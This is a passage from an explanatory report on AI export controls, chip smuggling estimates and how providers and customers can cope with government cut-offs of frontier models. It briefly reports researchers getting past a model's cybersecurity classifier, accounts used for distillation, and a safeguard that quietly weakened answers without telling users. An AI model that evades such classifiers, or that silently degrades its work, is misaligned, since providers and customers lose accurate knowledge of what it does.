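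Two days later a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December.

A separate inquiry concerns chips that Commerce licensed for China. Two senior Democrats wrote in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that some approved buyers were fronts with no physical presence at their listed addresses. Even if that is true, the sales were licensed, so they would count as evasion only if the applicants had lied to get the licences.

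### How many restricted chips reached China

Several groups have tried to estimate how many restricted chips people have smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, modeled the smuggling that took place in 2024, using public reports and allowing for how reliable they are (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI estimated the total through the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents, a measure of computing power. It later compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records (*Geopolitics of AI*). SemiAnalysis measures the chips by the electricity they draw.

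| Source | Date | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | June 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 | Probabilistic model based on public reports |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents (90% confidence); median 660,000 | Indictments and press investigations, with an allowance for undetected smuggling |
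| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 2024–25 | More than $3 billion through Malaysia | Gap between two countries' trade records |
| SemiAnalysis, relayed by AIAIAI.FYI | December 2026 | Not given | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Own data; method not given |

CNAS's median of 140,000 and Epoch AI's median of 660,000 are compatible because CNAS covered one year and Epoch AI covered several. Their units also differ, since CNAS counts chips, while Epoch AI counts each B200 as more than two H100s.

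Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100 equivalents, almost exactly its low estimate of the total. The public therefore already knows about nearly all the smuggling if the low estimate is right, but less than a fifth of it if the high estimate is right. Some of the documented smuggling is also unproven, since indictments and press reports can be wrong.

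Epoch AI says the documented 300,000 would equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies a lawful total of roughly 1.2 million. On that basis, smuggled chips would make up 35 per cent of China's total computing power at the median estimate, 19 per cent at the lower bound and 57 per cent at the upper bound. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

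To check its model, CNAS found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities that sellers claimed implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can exaggerate and two may advertise the same goods. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to reach the $1 billion figure for about three months of 2025 in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

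The trade records provide a check that does not depend on informants. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 H100s. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, because customs records often differ for goods that pass through a third country. The comparison also covers only one route.

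The same rough conversion puts SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts at about 1.1 million H100s, since each draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. That is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, but it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

### Hosted models and the distillation accusations

A barred customer can use a hosted model without smuggling chips, by buying access from an intermediary with an account in a permitted country. The rule involved is usually the provider's contract. If a Chinese developer reaches Claude this way and the intermediary lies about who the customer is, the developer is evading Anthropic's terms but probably not US export law, since ordinary access to a hosted model was not clearly an export even in June 2026. Anthropic can close the account or sue, but prosecutors would need to charge another offence, such as fraud.

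Providers worry most about customers who use this access to copy a model through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

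Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. They have a point, because American companies distil their own models too and no US law forbids the technique as such. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) also cites an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

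Whether a campaign was evasion depends on how the company got the other model's answers. A laboratory that trains on published outputs has hidden nothing, but one that opens thousands of accounts under false names, knowing that the provider bars it, meets all three elements for a breach of contract. Outsiders have little means of checking the advisory's accusation, because the agencies behind it can see intelligence that the public cannot.

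### What detection can do

A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a data centre, a cloud company and then a tenant. When a senator asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about companies that rent out computing power, he answered that their users are "not my customers". Each party in the chain knows its own buyer best, so investigators need several kinds of check.

#### Customer checks

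A cloud company can ask for a customer's identity, owners, key staff and purpose before renting out a large number of chips. Its billing records also show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *HARDWARE-LEVEL GOVERNANCE OF AI COMPUTE* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code.

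These checks work less well when a customer spreads its work over several providers, because each sees only its own part. Software can also help identify what a customer is running. In one set of tests, classifiers using signs such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But the customers in those tests were not trying to disguise their work, and Ansari found no systematic test against customers who were.

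Providers of hosted models look for groups of accounts that behave like a single customer, for example by sending similar requests at the same times. Keeping logs makes this easier, which is one reason Anthropic wanted to retain conversations for 30 days.

#### Inspections

In an end-use inspection, officials compare the machines at a site with the sales records. They can catch a company whose servers are missing or never existed. But an inspection covers one day, and finding the right chips does not show who used them on other days. American agents also need the host country's consent. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country helps with American checks but does not enforce American export controls (IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026)). Singapore has complained that Washington gave only "limited" help with Singapore's own investigation. The results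 of the June 2025 inspection at Megaspeed are not public.

#### Chip location

Huang told senators that Nvidia has deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help verify the identity and location of chips beyond its immediate customers. One general way to check a location is to time a chip's reply to a message from a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so:

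greatest possible distance (km) = 200 × reply time (ms) ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because a busy network can delay a reply from a chip in the next building. The method may be too coarse near a border, since a circle of 600 kilometres around Hanoi includes part of southern China. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply, so the lack of a reply is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling. Huang conceded that some customers and countries may refuse the tool. The subject is sensitive in China, where the internet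 regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions and back doors in the company's chips.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. Within six months of enactment, advanced chips would need built-in location verification before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it. The Act would cover customers who refuse to install a voluntary tool, but it would not catch remote use, because a rented chip in Johor would pass every location check.

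Hardware that measured how much work a chip does would come closer to detecting forbidden use, but someone would still have to identify the user. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough.

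## What a provider can build so that a partial ban does not become a total shutdown

The checks that help a provider catch customers who hide their owners or location can also help it obey a partial ban without cutting off everyone else. A provider that can identify the banned users can block only them. Otherwise, it has to block a larger group that it can identify, which may be all its customers.

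A provider can build controls that restrict access by user, location, model or function. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic could restrict access by model, so it kept Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models running. But it could not tell American users from foreign users, even in the same place, so both groups lost access to Fable 5.

### Why nationality is hardest to sort by

| An order against | What the provider already has | How sorting fails |
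|---|---|---|
| Named accounts | Customer records | The customer opens another account under a false name |
| Payments from a country | Billing records | A reseller pays |
| Connections from a country | The internet address behind each request | A virtual private network hides the location |
| People of a nationality | Usually nothing | Many identity documents omit it, and one business account may serve thousands of people |

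A provider routinely collects the first three kinds of record, so it can act on them within hours. But it has to ask people for documents to learn their nationality.

The June letter was even harder to comply with because its restrictions depended on both a user's legal status and their location. A provider that sorted users by passport alone would have wrongly blocked a French green-card holder in Chicago and wrongly admitted an American visiting Paris.

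Much of the use is also indirect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which send requests through an API. The provider can see the company's API key but not which employee made the request. If an agent works unattended on a task that five people set up, it isn't clear whose nationality counts.

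Small errors in screening users also matter. Suppose a provider has 10 million users in the United States, 400,000 of whom are foreign persons under export law. A check that wrongly passes one foreign person in 100 would let in 4,000, and BIS can fine a company even for accidental unlicensed exports. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. With so little time, a cautious lawyer might have advised a full shutdown even if the company had a fairly good check. A provider therefore needs to agree with officials beforehand on how accurate its check must be.

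### Verified identity and citizenship

On 8 June, four days before the order, Anthropic published a revised privacy policy to take effect on 8 July. ConductAtlas compared the two versions and found a new clause that lets the company ask users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". The company can then collect an image of a government identity document, the information on it, a photo or video of the user, and a template of the user's face.

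The date of the policy change rules out HSF Kramer's claim that it was a response to the order. The firm also wrote that the policy now covers citizenship and nationality, which the clause does not name, although "the information appearing on" a passport would include them. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, Anthropic had been preparing age checks since December 2025, and one of its engineers said the update was unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout.

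The check would not have kept Fable 5 online. As Gizmodo notes, driver's licences in most states don't show citizenship, and foreigners on visas can get one. A US passport would prove citizenship, but only about half of Americans have one. Many others could prove it only with a birth certificate, which would fail because Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a document with a photo. Techzine adds that the clause does not apply to business subscriptions, where a sudden loss of service probably does the most harm.

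A provider could build a real eligibility check from the same parts. It would accept a US passport or green card, compare the photo with a live selfie, and keep only the result and the date. Deleting the images limits what a thief or a government could later take. Anthropic's contractor, Persona Identities, currently holds the images, and Anthropic can open them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

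Users have reasons to be wary. Gizmodo reports that Discord, a chat service, dropped its own plan to use Persona after researchers found that the contractor had compared people's biometric data with government watchlists. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, face templates may also count as biometric information under state privacy laws. In Illinois a person can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation, so a mistake affecting 100,000 people there could cost $100 million.

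Timing matters as much as accuracy. If the provider starts checking on the day of the order, millions of people will have to photograph their passports at once, and some of the photos will be poor. Offering a voluntary check in advance to customers who need continuity would spread out the work and spare everyone else the loss of privacy, but most people will not bother until they lose access.

### Regional endpoints and vetted accounts

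A regional endpoint is a separate network address for one part of the world, usually with its own servers. A provider that already runs several to satisfy data laws can close one and leave the others open. This would work for an order against a single country, but not for one as broad as June's.

Sending requests a long way adds little delay. Sydney is about 15,700 kilometres from Virginia, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 157 milliseconds for the round trip, whereas a model takes many seconds to write a long answer. Queues are the bigger problem because separate regions can't share their load.

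A provider can sort users more reliably by giving accounts to vetted organisations. It checks a company's legal name, registration and purpose once, and the company controls who logs in. Amazon has sold a separate American cloud, GovCloud, in a similar way since 2011. It screens customers and has US citizens run the servers. The Commerce Department used a list of organisations to bring back Mythos 5 on 26 June, which removed the need to sort individuals by nationality.

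The list also has to work wherever customers buy access. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, but still had to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A provider that can tell which of its direct customers a ban covers, but can't do the same for those who buy through a cloud company, would have to cut off all its cloud customers.

Small firms are less likely to get on a list of approved customers. Approved accounts are also tempting targets because they give access to the version with fewer safeguards, so one stolen password may be more useful to an attacker than many ordinary accounts.

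### Switches for single capabilities

The blocks that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5 work as switches on one set of weights, as Heloir Yan explains in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 has all the blocks. Mythos 5 lifts the one on cybersecurity work but keeps the others, and a separate biology programme lifts the biology block but keeps the cybersecurity one.

With switches like these, a provider could obey an order against hacking assistance by turning off one function for some or all users, without affecting the accountant or the novelist. But the June letter restricted the models as a whole, so turning off the cybersecurity function would not have satisfied it.

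Officials also had reason to distrust the switch, since Amazon's researchers had just found a way past it. The switch is a classifier around a model that still has the skill, so anyone who fools the classifier can use the skill. A provider could train a separate model without that skill, but the extra training would cost money, and the new model might be worse at ordinary programming.

Even an imperfect switch lets the two sides negotiate over something smaller than the whole model. Anthropic got Fable 5 back partly by training a classifier against the reported technique. To react faster next time, it is setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it plans to deploy initial countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

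Tighter screening slows users down as well as denying them some answers. OpenAI's classifiers check GPT-5.6's output as the model generates it. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the output while a larger model reviews the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. The company warned that this would sometimes delay or block legitimate work.

### Automatic fallback to a weaker model

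If Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index. The figures are compatible because one counts users' sessions and the other counts test tasks, which probably include more science and security questions than daily use does.

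Both figures date from around the launch. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable 5 returned in July with its new classifier, some users complained of restricted coding and blocked questions about basic biology.

The API returned a refusal for a flagged request unless the developer had turned on fallback. If a company had not read the documentation, its software could fail on requests that the app would have passed to Opus 4.8.

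Anthropic at first treated requests for help with building frontier language models differently from other subjects. A safeguard made Fable 5 less effective on these requests without telling users. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After complaints, it switched to a visible fallback, according to an announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Visibility matters to a bank that has promised its regulator to use only the model it tested for a task, because the bank needs a record of which model gave each answer.

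The same mechanism can also work when a whole model becomes unavailable. The provider or the customer names a substitute in advance, and requests go there if the first choice is unavailable. The substitute has to be a model that the same order is unlikely to cover. Mythos 5 could not have replaced Fable 5, because they share weights and one letter stopped both, but Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Automatic routing can also violate an order. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company's software may adopt the newest model by itself, or keep sending requests to a restricted model through an alias, a general name that the provider points at a particular model. The routing rules therefore need to specify which users may reach which models. Otherwise, a system designed for continuity could send a foreign employee's request to the forbidden model.

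### Rules for foreign staff

The June letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so sorting customers perfectly would have solved only part of the problem. A developer can prepare by separating three kinds of internal access: viewing the weights or source code, changing the safeguards, and using the model through the same interface as customers. Export law has long treated the first as sensitive. An order like June's covers all three, so the company needs to be able to revoke each one for specific employees within an hour.

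The provider also needs enough eligible people in each critical team to run and repair the model without their ineligible colleagues. Training substitutes is expensive, and a smaller group has to cover nights and weekends.

American employers already record whether each worker is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone else allowed to work, so they have much of the information they need, but they have to be careful how they use it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over export checks that required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work. A rule that limits access to one model while an order is in force is easier to defend than one that keeps foreigners out of a job.

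### Staged release

A provider can also make a shutdown less disruptive by limiting how many people depend on a model in its first weeks. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 because the White House's cyber director and its science and technology office asked it to start with a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

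OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). About 20 companies got preview access on 26 June. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" their participation with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

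#### What OpenAI gained and gave up

OpenAI never had to withdraw GPT-5.6, whereas Fable 5 went offline for 19 days after customers had spent three days building on it. A delayed launch is easier to plan around than a withdrawal. Nobody can know whether Commerce would have sent OpenAI a letter if the company had refused, but the order against Anthropic was only two weeks old, so OpenAI had good reason to take the possibility seriously.

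In return, OpenAI let the government influence its customer list, which no statute required it to do. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance for the wider launch: "No such permission is required or granted" (quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That is legally correct, though June's order had made refusal risky. Altman also said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

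Some of the burden fell on other people. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said it should not become the long-term default. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) warns that the 30-day review in the June executive order could hurt businesses that compete by adopting new models early. The approved partners get a head start on their rivals.

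#### Why testing did not protect Fable 5

Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 and worked with it to reduce the risks, but Commerce still stopped the model three days after launch. By May 2026 every major American developer had already agreed to let CAISI examine unreleased models, and the office had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

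Officials learn from testing what the testers found, but that doesn't commit the government to leave the model unrestricted when someone else finds more flaws. Millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers did not. Staged release reduces this risk more than testing alone, because users may find the first flaws while only a few companies have access. If Fable 5 had gone first to 20 companies, including Amazon, Amazon's researchers might have reported the same jailbreak without putting the public's access at risk.

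An agreement on the order of steps after such a report would help most. The provider could first tighten the classifier, then send all cybersecurity requests to an older model, then limit access to vetted organisations, and withdraw the model only if those measures failed. The voluntary framework that officials and developers agreed in August may contain something similar, but the administration has not published it, and a provider that hasn't seen the criteria can't design its customer tiers around them. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that it is also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

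OpenAI combined several of these measures in September for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. It slowed the release to add safety tests, started with a limited set of organisations and planned to open the model to paying customers within days. It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If officials object to those abilities, OpenAI can withdraw them from the testers without changing the public version.

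### Copies of the weights in several countries

Running a model in several countries protects the service against a local court order, a power cut or a dispute with one host government. But each copy of the weights is another target, and a provider can't take back a stolen copy.

The two risks grow differently. All the sites must fail for local trouble to stop the whole service, but a thief needs only one of them. Let *n* be the number of sites, *s* the yearly chance of a local shutdown at each, *t* the chance that someone steals or seizes the copy there, and *h* the chance that the home government stops the model everywhere. If these events are independent:

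chance of a total shutdown = h + (1 − h) × s<sup>n</sup>

chance of losing a copy = 1 − (1 − t)<sup>n</sup>

The table uses invented values of 10 per cent for *s*, 1 per cent for *t* and 5 per cent for *h*.

| Sites | Total shutdown in a year | Loss of a copy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 4.9% |

On these numbers, the second site provides most of the benefit, and the fourth and fifth add almost nothing except theft risk. In practice, though, a thief with an administrator's password might reach every site at once, and a provider may need more than two sites to have enough chips left when one closes. The choice of country also matters, since some governments are much more likely than others to seize a server.

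If a provider encrypts the model weights on disk and keeps the keys in its home country, police who seize a switched-off server cannot use the weights. A running server is more exposed because it has to decrypt the weights to use them. Some newer chips can hide the decrypted weights from the server's owner, though someone with the machine in a laboratory has more ways to attack it.

Where the keys are kept also determines how independent the foreign site is. If they are in San Francisco, the developer can shut down a site in Norway remotely, and an American official can order it to do so. If a Norwegian company holds them, the site could physically keep running, but Norway's government could demand the keys, and the developer might be unable to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

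US law would affect even a site with its own keys. An American developer has to obey an order like June's at all its sites, and a Norwegian operator that kept running despite the order would risk penalties and might lose its supply of American chips.

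## What customers and governments can hold in reserve

A provider cannot lawfully keep a model running once its own government orders it shut down, however many sites the provider has. Customers who need the work to continue must have an alternative ready. Many choose a second supplier, but one order may stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several suppliers that seemed independent.

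### Two American suppliers and one order

A hypothetical company in Lyon can switch between two American providers. The figures here are invented for illustration. In any year there is a 5 per cent chance of a US order that cuts foreigners off from every American frontier model. Each provider also has a 5 per cent chance of failing alone, perhaps because of bankruptcy or an order against it only.

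chance that both fail = shared risk + (1 − shared risk) × (own risk)²

= 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 5.2 per cent

Adding a second American provider would cut the company's risk of losing its service in a given year from 9.8 to 5.2 per cent, so it is worth having. A third would lower the risk only to 5.0 per cent, and no number of American suppliers can bring it below 5 per cent.

If the company instead pairs one American provider with a local fallback that fails in 5 per cent of years for unrelated reasons, it loses both in 0.098 × 0.05, or about 0.5 per cent of years. That is less than a tenth of the risk with two American providers.

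The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two risks are unrelated. A US order could also stop the local fallback if the fallback needs a licence check from a server in Seattle, or if its operator fears American penalties. If there is a one-in-ten chance of this, the joint risk doubles to 1.0 per cent. At one in two it is 2.9 per cent, and if the order is certain to stop the fallback, the risk returns to 5.2 per cent.

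These calculations count any year in which both suppliers fail, even if they fail months apart. Separate faults rarely happen in the same week, whereas a single order stops every supplier it covers on the same day, so an independent fallback is better than the figures suggest.

The June 2026 order covered two Anthropic models, so it was not a common-cause loss of this kind. A customer with an OpenAI account could have switched that evening. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, expects customers to conclude that Washington could also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order gave them some reason to think so. Washington has never cut off all American frontier models at once, so any figure for the shared risk is a guess.

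### What earlier cut-offs stopped

Sanctions had interrupted ordinary cloud services several times before 2026, and those cases show what fails besides the software.

The United States sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch lender owned by Russia's Alfa Bank, on 6 April 2022, according to bobwessels.nl. Microsoft shut off the staff's email, and Amazon said it would withdraw the bank's cloud storage. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked the bank's accounts, and the company that connected it to the European payment system stopped serving it. On 22 April a Dutch court declared the bank bankrupt although it was solvent, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*. Its trustees then had to sue for access to the bank's email. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank* reports that the court threatened Microsoft with fines of €10 million a day.

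Nayara Energy, which owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, lost Microsoft's services because of EU sanctions. The EU sanctioned the company on 18 July 2025, citing the 49.13 per cent stake held by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within days, Nayara's staff lost Outlook and Teams, and the company could no longer access its own data and tools, S&P Global reported. Nayara turned to an Indian email provider, Rediff, as a stopgap (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*) and sued in Delhi. Microsoft restored everything on 30 July, two days after the court took up the case.

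No public evidence shows that the EU told Microsoft to cut off Nayara. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) suggests that the EU's sanctions listing bound Microsoft's European staff and subsidiaries, and that suspending Nayara's service everywhere was the easiest way to avoid a breach. The case matters to anyone who plans to replace American suppliers with European ones, because EU sanctions can also lead to a cutoff.

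#### The International Criminal Court

In the third case, which is ongoing, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both may be true if somebody closed Khan's account without ending the court's contract.

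The court began to prepare for worse by replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) puts the number of workstations at about 1,800. By September 2026 the court had also made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance and paid staff months in advance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

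On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the International Criminal Court as an institution. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the Treasury also issued a 180-day licence, expiring in early April 2027, for transactions needed to keep the court operating, and separate exemptions for technology services, pensions and detainees. Quell (2026) wrote in *‘Piece by piece’* that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies. But one of the licences covers telecommunications and enterprise software, according to the titles reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that this licence has no end date (*媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*, 2026).

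The International Criminal Court prepared most visibly for the loss of its software, which Washington has so far allowed it to keep. It has had more trouble with payments and partners. *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) reports that at least 20 human rights organisations have ended or sharply reduced their work with the court. The court's new office software, openDesk, is still useful because the US Treasury can withdraw a licence at any time. However, openDesk replaces email and document software, but not the court's evidence systems. The prosecutor's office signed a five-year contract in 2022 with Relativity, a Chicago company, for the software its staff use to review evidence, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

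#### How long a reserve has to last

Several of these interruptions were short. Nayara got its services back within two weeks. Christakis notes that Adobe announced in October 2019 that it would close its accounts in Venezuela to comply with a US order, then got a licence within weeks. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. A reserve that can keep essential work running for a month would have covered all three. It would not have saved Amsterdam Trade Bank, which failed in 16 days because other banks would not handle its money.

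### Comparing the reserves

An order needs a legal connection to what it restricts, through territory, American technology, nationality, headquarters or ownership, or the currency of payment. A reserve is useful to the extent that it removes the connection the order relies on.

| Reserve | Hook it removes | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier in the same country | None | The same order |
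| Second supplier in another country | The first supplier's headquarters | Its own government |
| Stored open weights and chips to run them | Any provider's headquarters | Lack of replacement chips; local law |
| Cloud run by a local company | The operator's headquarters | American software and chips; fear of penalties |
| Contract terms | None | Any order that makes the service unlawful |
| Manual procedures | All five, for the AI service | Too few trained staff |

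If a government sanctions the customer itself, every option in the table that involves a supplier becomes less reliable, because each supplier has to decide whether to keep dealing with the customer.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably subject to different governments, plus an open-weight model running in their own country. Finding suppliers under different governments is difficult because frontier models come only from the United States and China, and a hospital in Lyon that hesitates to send patient data to California will hesitate more to send it to Hangzhou. For most Western customers, the practical backup is therefore an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

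### Open weights as a reserve

Nobody can revoke a model that a customer has already downloaded, but the customer still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100s and leave no room for processing queries. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that comes to about $2.6 million, plus electricity and people who know how to run it. A large bank can afford this, but a small clinic would have to use a smaller model or share a machine with others.

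Renting chips only after losing access to a model is cheaper than owning them but unreliable, because everyone else who lost the same model will want to rent them that week. It makes more sense to own enough chips for essential tasks and use them for routine work the rest of the year.

Many users of open-weight models have no such reserve. A July letter from the Little Tech Association, an American start-up lobby, cites a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator. Nearly half of the companies that answered ran most of their live workload on open-weight models, mainly through American inference providers or on their own hardware. A customer in Lyon who uses Kimi K3, a Chinese model, through a host in Virginia could lose access because of American restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping the weights in local storage, with enough computing capacity to run them, because a government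 can close a download site or a hosting service as easily as an API.

The substitute also has to behave acceptably. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. A company whose agents have run on Claude for a year needs to learn how they behave on Kimi K3 before it has to switch, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski want regular failover tests for critical work.

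#### How far behind Kimi K3 is

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results on 23 July. In one test, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. In the other, they had to attack a simulated company network, where going from entry to full control takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

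| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the first test, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model, so open models are improving. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the right-hand column shows more than an ordinary customer would get. Kimi K3's overall score is based on only that set of 41 flaws.

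The tests came before GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison leaves out the newest closed model. A defender who fell back from that model to Kimi K3 would now probably lose more than the July results show.

How much harm comes from falling back on a weaker model depends on the work. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting security alerts, ranking patches and reviewing code do not need the best model available. Summarising insurance claims does not need it either. But with a reserve model half as good, a defender looking for unknown flaws in a power company's software may fall behind an attacker who still has the stronger model.

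#### The dispute over Chinese weights

In the same month, it emerged that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which many customers would fall back on. Two groups objected within days. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It asked for safeguards based on what a model can do and how it is deployed, not on whether its weights are published. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models are single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect.

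OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and both were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. All these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if anyone can run a strong model, and closed developers lose customers to free models.

In their letter, the start-ups accept tougher rules for models that a company under an adversary's control operates remotely, at least in government and critical infrastructure, but oppose them for published weights that an American company runs itself, provided the foreign developer has no continuing control and receives no data. This distinction is useful because a rule based on it would not affect stored weights. A broader rule could stop American hosts and download sites from carrying Chinese models, and customers abroad who rely on those hosts would lose both their main supplier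 and their reserve to restrictions by the same government.

A ban of that kind would not directly stop a German company from running a copy it already had, unless the US government tied the ban to the company's American chips. The Chinese government could withhold the next generation of models. In both cases, stored weights would keep working but slowly fall behind newer models.

### Clouds that a local company runs

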